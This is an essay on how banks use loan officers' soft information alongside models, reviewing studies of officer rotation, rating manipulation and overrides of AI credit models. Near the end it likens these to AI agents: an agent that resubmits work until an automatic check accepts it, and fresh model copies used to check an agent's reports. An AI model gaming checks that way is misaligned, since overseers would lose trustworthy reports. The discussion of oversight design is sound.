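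The most serious challenge comes from Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* They fitted default models to millions of mortgages of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016. Private securitization, which financed subprime lending, had all but disappeared by 2008. If it had been the main reason default models failed, they should have worked well afterwards, but they didn't. A model fitted to 2009 loans overpredicted defaults on 2015 home-purchase loans by 42 percent, even when given the actual later county house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, typically did worse than the older statistical method.

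Kiefer and Mayock conclude that default models are unstable because the economy and people's expectations keep changing. For example, in 2007 a borrower with no down payment was about 18 percentage points more likely to default than one who had put down more than 40 percent, but in 2016 the difference was under one point. Mixing good and bad economic years in the training data made the older method more stable but made little difference to the random forest.

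So a model's failure is weak evidence on its own that lenders have stopped using judgment. But general instability doesn't explain why interest rates converged fastest among borrowers with low scores. In 2019 lenders still sold about three in five of their loans, mostly to or through government-backed bodies. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the largest buyers, set strict rules for lenders. The period after 2008 therefore isn't a clean test of what happens when lenders bear the risk themselves. The economy probably accounts for a large part of the subprime error and lost judgment for some of the rest, though nobody has a reliable figure for either.

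Alternatively, the hard information may have been false. The researchers checked whether borrowers had inflated their credit scores by looking for scores that dropped soon after the loan. Such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, the opposite of what this explanation requires. Other kinds of misreporting are harder to dismiss. Keys and colleagues cite evidence that some sellers reported inflated house prices, which would make loan-to-value ratios look safer than they were. Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2009), in *Liar's Loan?*, studied falsified information at a large mortgage bank and found that loans from outside brokers performed significantly worse than those from the bank's own officers. Black (2015) quotes the economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi as saying that research links both privately securitized and low-documentation mortgages to high rates of fraud.

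Rajan and his co-authors reply that a careful lender would have caught the lies, so failing to catch them is also a failure to collect soft information. That is partly fair, but it stretches the idea of soft information a long way. Comparing loans by paperwork can't settle whether lying or missing soft information was to blame, because an applicant who doesn't have to prove her income can easily exaggerate it. The two explanations call for different remedies, since an auditor with access to tax returns can catch a false income but can't recover an impression that no loan officer formed.

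Lower funding costs are easier to rule out as the main cause. If they had led lenders to knowingly lend to riskier borrowers, lenders should have charged those borrowers more, and interest rates would have varied more among borrowers with the same credit score.

### Borrowers at 619 and 621

Better evidence about cause and effect comes from loans to borrowers with credit scores near 620. Investors treated that score as a dividing line, following an old guideline from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Keys and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, report that lenders securitized nearly twice as many low-documentation loans just above 620 as just below it, and sold them more than a month faster. The loans just above the line defaulted significantly more often, even though a borrower with a score of 621 is hardly different from one with 619 and, if anything, slightly safer.

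The economists Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman argued that lenders had adopted 620 as their own screening rule, whether or not the loans were easier to sell. The original researchers replied that their critics had mixed loans from different markets. They also pointed to New Jersey and Georgia, where laws against predatory lending made loans harder to sell for a time. The gap at 620 disappeared in those states and came back after the laws were weakened. This favours the view that easier selling led to laxer screening, at least near 620.

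At one subprime lender, borrowers with credit scores just above 620 were more often self-employed, which usually means a less steady income. The lender had recorded this but didn't pass it on to investors. Employment status is hard information, so even hard information can be left out of the decision just because nobody reports it to the people setting the price.

### Training on decisions that somebody else screened

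The same problem can arise for any system, including AI, that learns from records made while people were screening by judgment. Suppose an online lender trains a model on a bank's old loans and then lends without officers. Even if the model predicts the bank's loans very accurately, it will tend to underestimate the risk of the new ones, especially for applicants whom an officer would have questioned closely. Removing the officers is enough to cause this, even if no one games the system. A more powerful learning method won't fix it, because the applicants the officers refused are missing from the data.

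If the lender wants to keep the officers' judgment, it has to make somebody's pay depend on how the loans turn out. Keys and colleagues suggest that lenders who sell loans should have to keep the riskiest slice of each pool. If the lender doesn't want to use officers, it can approve a small random sample of applicants with no screening and see how many default. In the example above, lending to everyone earns 200 instead of 280, so the test costs 80 for every hundred applicants and shows that the true default rate is 10 percent. But the test measures only the people applying at the time. If people learn that the lender no longer interviews anyone, those who expected to fail the interview may start to apply.

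## Loan officers who rate their own borrowers

A lender that keeps its loan officers has to ask them what they think of each borrower, and they often have a stake in the answer. Officers who earn a commission want the loan to go through, and those who made a loan two years ago would rather not report that the borrower is now in trouble. Economists have worked out how much information people can convey when they have such a stake in what they report. Changes to rules or pay at several banks have also shown what makes officers' reports better or worse.

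### How much a biased officer can tell head office

In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis of cheap talk, such as the Little Rock officer's praise for his own borrowers. In their model, one person knows something, another has to act on it, and both know how far their interests differ.

Suppose a loan officer knows the right size of loan for a shop owner. It could be anything from zero to $1 million, with every amount equally likely. Head office wants to lend exactly the right amount, while the officer always wants to lend $50,000 more. On a scale from 0 to 1, this gap, *b*, is 0.05. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the actual loan and the amount it wants to lend.

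Head office can't rely on the officer to name the right amount. If it believed him, he would add $50,000 to every figure. Head office would learn to subtract $50,000, so he would add $100,000, and soon head office could learn nothing from his figures.

The loan officer can still be believed if he is vague. Suppose he says only that the loan should be small, medium or large, and head office lends the average amount for that category. This works if an officer whose borrower falls exactly on a boundary doesn't care which of the two categories he reports. Each category must therefore be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.2 here. The three categories then have widths of *w*, *w* + 0.2 and *w* + 0.4. These add up to 1, so *w* is about 0.13 and the boundaries are at about 0.13 and 0.47.

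Head office lends $67,000, $300,000 or $733,000, depending on the officer's report. Suppose a borrower should get $100,000, but the officer would like her to have $150,000. If he truthfully reports "small", she gets $83,000 less than he wants. If he reports "medium", she gets $150,000 more than he wants, so he tells the truth.

A fourth category won't fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2. In general, *N* categories are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. Once *b* reaches 0.25, even two won't fit, so head office learns nothing from what the officer says. The table shows the best case for several gaps, with the typical error measured as the root-mean-square distance from the right loan.

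| Extra amount the officer wants | Most categories possible | Typical error if he reports | Typical error if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 7 | $57,000 | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | 3 | $126,000 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 | 2 | $176,000 | $100,000 |
| $250,000 | 1 (no information) | $289,000 | $250,000 |

If the officer sets the loan size himself, the loan is too big by exactly the amount he wants to add. In every row, this error is smaller than the one head office makes by listening to him. So a bank with mildly biased officers may do better to let them decide than to ask for their opinion, which fits Stein's case for local authority.

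The highest category, "large", is also the widest. It covers everything from $467,000 up, so head office learns the least from an officer's most favourable rating.

The model assumes that nobody ever finds out whether the officer told the truth. In a bank, somebody usually does, because the bank can see whether the borrower repays.

### An officer who expects a successor

At a multinational bank in Argentina, each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and then rated the firm's prospects every month, so a bad rating suggested that her own recommendation had been unwise. The bank's policy was to move officers to new borrowers after about three years. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008, published in a journal in 2010) used this policy to find out when officers told the truth.

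The records covered 100 officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms. Officers rated firms from 1 (safest) to 5, but 4 and 5 were only for firms already in default, so officers used their judgment only in choosing among 1 to 3. A computer rated each firm separately, using its accounts, collateral and repayment history but not the officer's opinion.

In the first two and a half years of a loan officer's relationship with a firm, the chance that it would end in any given month was below 5 percent. In months 34 to 36, that chance rose above 15 percent. Of the relationships that reached month 34, 58 percent ended within the next three months. The date depended only on when the officer had started handling the firm, not on how the firm was doing, so she could anticipate it.

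A firm's real prospects also change over three years. To allow for this, the researchers used data from Argentina's central bank to compare each rating with the ratings other banks gave the same firm in the same month. They then measured how much more likely a firm rated 2 was to default within a year than a firm rated 1.

| Time since the officer took over the firm | Extra chance of default for a firm rated 2 rather than 1 |
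|---|---|
| One year | 20 percentage points |
| Two years | 0 |
| Three years | 28 percentage points |

After two years, the difference between a 1 and a 2 gave the bank no information beyond what other banks' ratings provided. Officers had been giving good ratings to firms that were likely to default. During the third year they downgraded many of these firms, and the average rating worsened by about 12 percent of a standard deviation. The computer's ratings showed no such pattern, so the officers had probably kept collecting the same documents while withholding bad news.

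Officers who ended up keeping their firms past the three-year mark had behaved the same way as those who moved, so the threat of a successor was enough to influence their behavior.

The bank used the more accurate ratings. The researchers estimate that its lending to these firms rose by about 41 percent relative to other banks' lending over most of the year before rotation. More bad news led to more lending because a firm rated 1 was now much more likely to deserve that rating.

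An officer's pay didn't depend on the accuracy of her ratings, and her bonus grew with the revenue from her firms. But a downgrade could hurt her standing. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15 percent fewer firms. If she kept quiet and her successor downgraded the firm, the damage was two to five times as great, depending on the estimate. A new officer who downgraded a firm in her first six months lost nothing, so she had no reason to cover for her predecessor.

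The researchers explain this with a model in which bad news about a loan suggests that the officer lends badly, but reporting it shows that she can at least spot trouble. A simplified example, which leaves out the model's allowance for changes in a firm's luck, illustrates how a successor affects her decision to report. Suppose half of all officers are skilled. A skilled officer makes a sound loan 80 percent of the time and notices 75 percent of her bad ones. For an unskilled officer, the figures are 20 and 25 percent.

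An officer who reports that her own loan has gone bad lowers the bank's estimate of the probability that she is skilled from 50 percent to 43 percent. If nobody will ever replace her, she does better to keep quiet and stay at 50 percent. If she keeps quiet and a successor is coming, the successor finds the problem half the time. The bank then concludes that she both made a bad loan and missed the problem, and its estimate falls to 8 percent. The other half of the time, the estimate rises to 62 percent. The average is 35 percent, so she does better to report the bad loan.

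Successors don't seem to have invented bad news to look perceptive, though they were free to. Downgrades were about ten times as common in the six months before the three-year mark as in the six months after it, and the successors' ratings predicted default about as well as their predecessors' last ones.

The study has some limits. The oldest quarter of the officers, those over 38, didn't change their ratings as rotation approached, presumably because their reputations were already settled. All the firms had started borrowing from the bank in 1997, so the earliest three-year marks fell in late 2000, when Argentina was in a recession and many firms really were getting worse. The comparison with other banks' ratings addresses most of that concern. The policy also produced honest ratings for only part of each relationship, and for much of the second year the bank was lending on ratings that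 contained very little information.

### What rotation costs

The threat of a successor works well, but the bank doesn't rotate its officers every year. Hertzberg and colleagues suspect this is because a departing officer takes her knowledge of borrowers with her, and an officer who expects to leave soon has less reason to learn about them. They suggest rotating officers at random, which would preserve the threat with fewer moves.

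Rotating loan officers can do serious harm when borrowers have few written records. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied crop loans at a state-owned Indian bank that moved its officers after about three years. The farmers had no accounts and paid no taxes, so the officer lent mostly on her own impression of them. Each loan was due in full after exactly 12 months, so a loan made in the last year of an officer's posting would come due under her successor.

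Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected posting were 10 percent more likely to default than earlier ones. The figure was 18 percent for the last three months and 22 percent for the last month. If a loan went bad after the handover, the bank couldn't tell whether the first officer had chosen the farmer badly or the second had failed to chase the money, so both had less reason to try.

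The evidence points more towards officers taking less care over loans they expected to hand on than towards broken relationships with farmers. Loans did worse even when the officer was due to leave but stayed, so the farmer never had to deal with a stranger. It also made no difference whether the farmer had borrowed from that officer before.

Officers at the same bank who were about to leave made fewer loans to farmers who had defaulted before, which agrees with the Argentine study. A past default is on file, where the next officer can find it and report it. So a successor keeps an officer honest about things the successor can show to management, but has much less effect on how honestly the officer reports an impression of a farmer's character. The Argentine ratings were partly soft, but they could be checked against interest payments and loan documents.

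### Entering the numbers again

A bank could ignore its officers' opinions and lend on hard information alone, as a large European bank did for its consumer loans. The officer typed in the applicant's income, expenses, assets and debts. A computer combined these with credit records into a rating from 1 (best) to 24 and rejected everyone whose rating was worse than a cut-off. The officer couldn't overrule the computer, but she could change what she had typed and ask for a new rating.

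*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) uses records of 242,011 applications from 2008 to 2010. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt at each rating, but a little-used risk system that most officers didn't know about had saved every attempt.

In one of these records, from May 2009, an officer entered an application for a loan of €4,000 from someone with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12 and the cut-off was 11, so the application failed. She changed the income to €1,950 and the debts to €10,000, and it passed. She then seems to have had second thoughts, because she corrected the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. So she put them back to €10,000 and made the loan.

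Officers earned a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary. The bonus depended on how much they lent and on what terms, not on whether borrowers repaid. After making a loan, they handed it to another department. The bank checked documents for a random sample of loans, but only afterwards.

In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because of the financial crisis but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Applications that first scored 12 had passed under the old cut-off but failed under the new one. Officers then made an average of 2.76 attempts at each of these applications, 0.83 more than before. The number of attempts hardly changed for applications with ratings that still passed easily.

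Honest correction of typing errors could explain some of this, but not all of it, because borrowers who were approved only after a correction repaid less well than others with the same final rating. An officer who rechecks only her rejections will push ratings upwards even if every correction is true, but the borrowers she approves as a result should repay as well as others with that rating.

| Final rating | Default within a year, one or two attempts | Default within a year, three or more attempts |
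|---|---|---|
| 14 (the cut-off in 2008) | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| 11 (the cut-off from 2009) | 7.8% | 10.1% |

Two notches above the cut-off, where nobody needed to cheat, the number of attempts made almost no difference to defaults. Defaults were also higher when the attempts followed each other quickly, and when the officer had reduced the applicant's debts or expenses. An officer needs a payslip to support a higher income but can leave out a debt without any paperwork. An applicant's first rating, rather than the change that followed, predicted default.

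Officers made fewer rating attempts for people who already banked there. Much of the rating for these customers came from the bank's own records of their accounts, which the officer couldn't edit. So the hard information that stayed reliable was the information that no one with a bonus at stake had handled. The published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) estimates that the incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

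### Paying for volume

Officers don't have to falsify anything for a bank to lose what they know. They can just stop acting on it.

In a 2005 pilot, one of the largest US commercial banks switched about half its small-business loan officers in New England from a fixed salary to 80 percent of that salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the dollars lent, a quarter on the number of loans, and a quarter on how quickly the officers decided. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, compared the two groups of officers before and after the change, using more than 30,000 applications.

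The bank chose the officers according to which of two personnel systems, left over from a merger, held their records. The choice was close to arbitrary, though not random, and the two groups had looked alike in 2004.

The number and quality of applications stayed about the same, although management had hoped that the officers would go out and find new customers. The officers instead approved more of the applications they already had. The number of loans rose by 31 percent and their average size by 15 percent. In the pilot group, 17 percent of the loans were for more than the customer had asked for, compared with about 3.5 percent elsewhere.

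The new borrowers had credit scores similar to those of earlier borrowers, and a model fitted to the previous year's loans predicted no extra defaults. But the default rate rose by 1.2 percentage points, from 4.3 percent. The most obvious explanation is that the officers were approving people they would once have had doubts about.

Further evidence comes from the risk ratings that officers at this bank gave each applicant. When officers earned fixed salaries, their ratings had a clear effect on who got a loan. In the pilot, that effect shrank by two-thirds, while outside credit scores counted for almost twice as much. The officers' ratings also stopped predicting which loans would default.

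Lost judgment probably explains only part of the defaults, because larger loans are riskier whoever approves them. Even among officers on fixed salaries, borrowers who received larger loans than they had requested were 2.8 percentage points more likely to default. Because nobody can observe soft information directly, the researchers have to infer its loss from what the hard information doesn't explain.

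The bank had safeguards. An officer lost her bonus if reviewers found fault with more than 5 percent of her approvals. The branch manager, whose pay didn't depend on the bonus scheme, sat on the committee that approved each loan. Neither safeguard seems to have helped much, perhaps because a reviewer can spot a missing document but not a doubt that the officer kept to herself. The scheme ended because of the default rate, which the bank's risk department checked every month. In early 2006 the department persuaded management to go back to fixed salaries.

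In *Loan Prospecting*, Heider and Inderst (2012) use a theoretical model to show that a bank may choose to disregard its officers' soft information altogether when competition makes finding customers more important.

Some of these officers believe their own biased ratings, so a test of sincerity would not catch the bias. Cole, Kanz and Klapper ran an experiment in which experienced Indian loan officers assessed loan applications under different pay schemes. Officers whose pay was more lenient about bad loans rated the same loans as significantly less risky than officers paid for performance did. The researchers conclude that pay distorted the officers' beliefs as well as their actions.

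### Signing for the rating

The Chinese reform that improved banks' risk ratings in 2002 and 2003 instead left the information soft and made one person responsible for it.

Qian and colleagues used loan records from a large state-owned bank with borrowers in more than 30 cities. Before the reform, a group of officers in the branch's investigation unit produced each rating together, and no individual was accountable if it was wrong. Afterwards, a single officer signed each rating, and the bank could hold that officer liable for a bad loan caused by an inaccurate rating. A committee still made the final decision, and at least one of its members had taken no part in the earlier steps.

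Qian, Strahan and Yang (2010) report in *The Impact of Organizational and Incentive Structures on Soft Information*, an early draft of the study, that among borrowers with similar accounts, more received a 1 or 2 after the reform, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). Before the reform, the ratings had no detectable effect on interest rates or loan sizes, so the bank had apparently been ignoring them. Afterwards, a better rating got the borrower a larger loan at a lower interest rate.

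Tougher ratings aren't necessarily more honest. An officer who is liable for bad loans, but not for turning away good customers, has a reason to rate everyone harshly. But in the published study, the ratings also became better at predicting which borrowers defaulted, which wouldn't have happened if officers had simply become harsher with everyone. The bank also gave the ratings more weight in setting interest rates after the reform, especially in the coastal provinces, where the researchers expected the incentives to be strongest. However, the study compares one bank before and after the reform, at a time when China's economy and its banks were changing quickly in other ways.

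The 2010 draft also found that ratings had less influence when a higher branch made the final decision, and it found weaker evidence that the ratings were less accurate in those cases. So accountability seems to work better when officers think someone will use their ratings.

### When a check reaches the officer

All of these banks checked their officers' work, but it mattered a great deal whether the results affected the officer. In Argentina, an officer lost a good part of her portfolio if a successor downgraded her rating. In China, officers signed their ratings. The European bank also learned about every default, but by then the loan belonged to another department and the default could no longer affect the officer's bonus.

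The person checking a rating must also have nothing to gain from the answer. The new officer in Argentina qualified because she hadn't made the loan and so couldn't be embarrassed by it. But the new officer in India would share the blame for a default and could do little to show whose fault it was.

Tying officers' pay to loan outcomes reduces the conflict of interest, which is *b* in the cheap talk model. But it works slowly, since a borrower can take a year or more to default, and it penalizes officers for bad luck. It also doesn't cover the customers they turned away. A fixed salary is a simpler way to reduce the conflict, although the New England bank dropped it because it gave officers little reason to look for business. For reports whose outcome nobody will ever see, economists have proposed peer prediction, which scores a report by how well it helps predict other people's reports.

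A bank doesn't need all of these at once. The Argentine officers had a bonus that pushed them to lend, but their ratings still became accurate when a successor was due to take over.

### A fresh copy takes over the file

An AI agent's closest equivalent to a successor is a fresh instance, a new copy of the model that takes over a case with no memory of the first copy's work. Suppose an agent manages a small firm's account for months and regularly reports on it. Its developers could then have a new instance reassess the firm from the original documents, and they could compare the two reports. Because this costs far less than moving a loan officer, they could do it often and at random.

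A finished model has no career to protect, so the arrangement would matter mostly during training. Developers could give a low score to an agent that left a problem for its successor to find, without penalizing one that reported the problem itself. The Argentine bank would have found it hard to waive the penalty. It had few ways to judge an officer's skill other than by her loans, so it was bound to hold a bad one against her. Developers can measure an agent's skill separately, on old cases where they know the answer.

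A weakness of handing a case to a second copy of the model is that both copies will tend to have the same blind spots, so a borrower who misled the first may mislead the second in the same way. If training rewards both copies for how the whole case turns out, the second also has a stake in the outcome. The Indian crop loans are a warning here too, because the second agent has nothing to check if the first agent's opinion came from an unrecorded phone call. That should happen less often with AI agents than with loan officers, because developers can keep the full transcript.

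In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues had one copy of the language model GPT-4 look for deliberately planted flaws in code that another copy had written. That experiment tested whether the checker catches the flaw, whereas the Argentine result is about whether people report more honestly because they expect a checker. The lending studies can't show whether a model would do the same. Developers could test this by training some agents with successors and some without, then comparing how well each group's reports predict what happens to the borrower.

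The European bank's problem applies more directly to AI. An agent that can resubmit its work until an automatic check accepts it is like a loan officer who can keep retyping a borrower's debts, and training will favour whatever gets the work accepted. The agent's developers can at least save every attempt. At the bank, borrowers who got through on the third try or later were noticeably worse risks than those with the same rating who got through on the first or second, and the official records didn't show the difference.

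## Loan officers who can overrule an AI model

The officers at the European bank had to retype a borrower's debts because they couldn't overrule the computer. Many lenders allow an override, in which the officer sees a model's recommendation and decides otherwise. This lets her act on information the model doesn't have, but it also lets her do a favour for a friend or hit a sales target.

In the pre-AI studies that Liberti and Petersen gathered, loan officers used this kind of discretion widely, but it rarely predicted repayment better than hard information did. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, call the evidence mixed. They cite a 2011 paper by Puri, Rocholl and Steffen, in which loans approved through discretion performed no differently from other loans, and a 2013 paper by Degryse and colleagues, in which discretion helped predict default.

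An average effect of overrides close to zero is hard to interpret, because the gains from what officers know about borrowers could be offsetting the losses from favours they do. To separate the two, researchers need to know what each officer knew and whom she wanted to please.

### A lender in Zhejiang

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses unusually good records from a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small business owners. Loan officers made the lending decisions until 2020, and from 2021 an AI model made all of them. The model had been charging risky borrowers high interest, so when regulators capped interest rates, it rejected too many applicants for the business to grow. In mid-2023 the company hired new loan officers and gave them the final say on loans.

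The model draws on more than 20,000 variables, including credit registry records, purchased data and personal spending. It recommends approval or denial and, in either case, a loan size, interest rate and term. An officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the salesperson who handled the application before making the decision.

The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The officers were much more generous than the model.

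| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Size of credit line | ¥126,947 | ¥161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | ¥13,377 (estimated) | ¥13,153 |

The model had recommended denial for 61 percent of these loans. For each loan, the researchers calculated the difference between what the lender earned and what it would have earned on the model's terms, as a percentage of the amount borrowed. On average, the officers reduced profit by 0.5 percent of the amount borrowed, but a few very bad loans pulled that average down. The median was a gain of 0.02 percent, and officers did better than the model on 52 percent of loans.

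### When the officers helped

Officers had to write comments justifying their decisions, which the researchers used to measure soft information. One officer noted that the borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest. Another wrote that the applicant was involved in a lawsuit, but as the plaintiff.

The researchers measured agency problems by looking for personal ties and pressure to approve more loans. The company had put up a large screen that showed officers how many loans their colleagues had approved so far that day. The researchers also tried to measure cognitive limits by looking for signs such as a complicated application or an officer who was probably tired.

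The table shows how much each circumstance changed the officer's contribution, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. The last two columns split the year at July 1, when the company began to judge officers by giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their loans over the previous 12 months. Before then it had no formal policy. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically significant.

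| Circumstance | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | +0.52 | +0.40 | +0.65 |
| Comment mentions family support | +0.86 | +0.41 | +1.34 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | +0.60 | +0.42 | +0.84 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 | +0.32 | +0.08* |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.05 | −1.58 | −0.40* |
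| Interest rate no higher than the salesperson suggested | −0.93 | −1.58 | −0.59 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 | −0.55 | −1.01 |
| Last working hour on Friday | −0.63 | −0.91 | −0.23* |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere | −1.39 | −1.01 | −2.03 |
| Officer had little recent experience of the industry | −0.68 | −0.43 | −1.34 |
| Half hour before dinner | −0.37 | −0.27* | −0.53 |

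After July, when defaults began to count toward their score, the officers seem to have made better use of what they knew. The benefit of family support roughly tripled, and the harm from a shared home province fell by three-quarters. By contrast, at the New England bank, where bonuses rewarded volume and speed, the officers' own ratings had stopped predicting default. For the officers scored on defaults, however, being behind colleagues did more harm after July, perhaps because the number of approvals still made up half the score. Complicated applications and tiredness also did more harm, and the researchers suggest this is because judging quality takes more mental effort.

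This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, with no comparison group of officers who stayed on the old terms. The officers were also fairly new and had six more months of practice by the second half of the year. The sample leaves out loans that hadn't matured when the researchers collected their data, which probably removed more of the later loans.

Soft information and favouritism both mattered more when an officer overruled the model's denial. In those cases, an explained lawsuit added 1.07 points, compared with 0.16 when the model had also recommended approval. A shared home province subtracted 1.62 points, compared with 0.49.

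Chen and colleagues also estimate how much each group of measures helps explain the officers' results. Their introduction gives 10.36 percent for soft information, 14.16 percent for agency problems and 38.16 percent for cognitive limits, but their table of results gives 9.03, 18.27 and 33.11 percent. These are shares of what the whole regression explains, which is only about 3 percent of the variation between loans.

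The large share attributed to cognitive limits is also doubtful, because nearly all of it comes from one measure, whether the borrower had loans elsewhere. Borrowers with other loans may be riskier, so an officer who lends them more than the model advised could lose money no matter how alert she is.

### What the comparison leaves out

The model's profit is hypothetical because nobody knows what would have happened on its terms. The researchers assume that a borrower with half the credit limit would have borrowed half as much. In their worked example, the model recommended a limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8 percent interest, and the officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8 percent. The client borrowed ¥100,000 and repaid it. The method credits the model with a loan of only ¥50,000 and a profit of ¥3,491, compared with ¥5,933 for the officer, so she appears to have added 2.44 percent.

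But the client could have borrowed the full ¥100,000 under the model's limit. At the model's rate, that loan would have made a profit of about ¥6,980, and the officer would have reduced profit by about 1 percent. For loans that went bad, the same assumption can make the model look too good by understating the loss. It's hard to say whether the average is too high or too low.

The 61 percent of loans that the model would have denied are a bigger problem, because a lender following the model wouldn't have made them. The researchers compare the officer's terms on these loans with those the model would have set if forced to lend. Their main conclusions also held when they replaced the model's interest rate with the previous month's average. Neither comparison shows whether the company gained by bringing officers back, so the −0.5 percent shouldn't be read as the cost of employing them.

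The study also covers only approved loans. In the example of the hundred borrowers, the officer's whole advantage over lending to everyone came from refusing seven bad borrowers. If officers in Zhejiang refused bad borrowers whom the model would have accepted, the study doesn't count the losses they avoided. It also leaves out the good borrowers they turned away.

Written comments are an imperfect measure of soft information too, because they include some hard information and omit the soft information that officers never wrote down. Some comments describe facts that the model didn't have but an outsider could verify, such as a lawsuit for which the client had provided proof of settlement. And an officer who felt uneasy about a client and cut the loan a little may have written nothing about it.

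### A slider for half the lenders

Costello and colleagues ran a randomised trial, so they did not have to guess what would have happened without discretion. The trial involved 428 companies that sell goods on credit. The companies used a platform called Credit2B, which uses a neural network to predict which customers will pay late and recommends a credit line for each customer.

The researchers gave half of the suppliers a slider, set at the recommended credit line, which they could move up or down to reflect their own knowledge. The other half saw only the recommendation. Suppliers with the slider deviated from the model's recommendation by 18 percent more than the others. They mostly shifted credit between customers and didn't lend more overall.

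The payment behaviour and credit scores of customers whose suppliers had the slider later improved more than those of the control group's customers, so discretion reduced credit risk. But the entire difference came from private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence.

Discretion increased credit risk among customers that several suppliers were competing for, but sales to those customers grew more. The suppliers may have knowingly accepted some late payment to win business. The model was trained only to predict late payment, so it couldn't weigh late payment against extra sales. An override that leads to more late payment may therefore still be a reasonable decision for the company.

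The trial was short, and the researchers couldn't observe how the people moving the slider were paid. The control group could also depart somewhat from the recommendations, so the trial compares more discretion with less. One of the researchers sat on the platform's advisory board.

### People against machines

When researchers compare people with a model, the model usually does better. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied a Chinese lender that used no scoring model from 2011 to 2015. The lender assigned applications to officers at random and charged all borrowers about the same interest rate, so the officers mainly decided how much to lend. They had a file of hard information and photographs of the business, and they could phone the borrower, relatives or coworkers.

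Liu trained a model on the hard information to predict repayment. He then had it reassign the loan sizes that the officers had given out each month, with the larger ones going to safer borrowers. He built a separate model of each officer, which predicted her loan sizes from the hard information alone, and treated whatever that model couldn't predict as soft information. This remainder also reflects moods and random errors, but it did predict which loans would be profitable.

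| Who set the loan sizes | Profit as a share of lending |
|---|---|
| Officers, using hard information only (estimated) | 14.0% |
| Officers, using hard and soft information (actual) | 15.6% |
| Machine learning model, using hard information only (estimated) | 21.5% |

Soft information was worth at least 1.6 points to the officers, but processing the hard information better was worth 7.5 points. The model found 147 useful variables in the file, while each officer used between 25 and 56. The lender lost 16 percent on the tenth of borrowers that the model ranked lowest, but it earned 15 percent on the tenth that the officers ranked lowest, almost as much as on the tenth they ranked highest. More experienced officers were no better at reading the numbers.

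Officers also overreacted to a single alarming number, such as a large fall in cash flow, and lent those borrowers too little. But the same numbers seem to have prompted them to ask questions. They spent 13 percent longer on these files, and the soft information they gathered predicted profit somewhat better. If a lender hid the alarming numbers to prevent the overreaction, its officers might also stop asking about them.

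Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, randomly assigned 140,000 car loan applications to people or to an automated system. The automated loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had 6.8 percent fewer defaults. In the published version, people did about as well as the system on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones. The gap was also wider where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues describe that conflict as a temptation to underprice loans to win the customer.

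### Three hundred applicants

An officer can be much worse than a model overall and still improve on it in some cases. Suppose a lender has 300 applicants in three groups of 100. Everyone in the first group will repay, as will 90 in the second and 50 in the third. As before, a good loan earns 5 and a default costs 50.

The model can sort borrowers into the groups but can't distinguish between people within a group, so it lends to everyone in the first group and nobody in the others. The officer reads the files too badly to tell the groups apart, but she is a fairly good judge of character. In every group, she approves 90 percent of the good borrowers and 30 percent of the bad ones.

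| Who decides | First group | Second group | Third group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer | 450 | 255 | −525 | 180 |
| The model | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| The model, except that the officer decides the second group | 500 | 255 | 0 | 755 |

In a direct contest the model beats the officer by 500 to 180, the kind of result that Liu reports, as do Jansen and his co-authors. If the officer can overrule the model only in the second group, she adds 255, much as the suppliers with the slider added something with their most obscure customers. If she can overrule it everywhere and ignores its advice, the lender goes back to 180. So it matters a great deal which decisions a person may overrule, in lending or anywhere else people supervise an AI system.

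The lender can't identify these groups in advance, but it can test for them by allowing overrides at random, as the slider trial did. The results from Zhejiang also suggest simple precautions, such as assigning an application to an officer from another province and turning off the screen.

Liu combined the officers' judgment with a model in another way, by training the model only on loans made by the officers who were best at gathering soft information. The model then gave more weight to the hard variables that tended to correlate with what those officers had learned. It made better decisions than either the officers or the ordinary model did alone.

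### Long relationships at Italian banks

A better model can also change the value of a long relationship with a bank. A bank that has dealt with a firm for ten years knows things about it that rival banks don't. In normal times the bank can charge the firm more, because a rival can't tell whether the firm is a good risk. In a crisis, the same knowledge can make the bank more willing to keep lending.

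Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, looked for this pattern in Italian loan records from 2019 and 2020, using the length of a relationship as a proxy for soft information. They found it at banks that didn't use AI to score borrowers. In 2019, longer relationships at these banks went with slower credit growth and higher interest rates, but when the pandemic came, the banks became more generous to long-standing customers.

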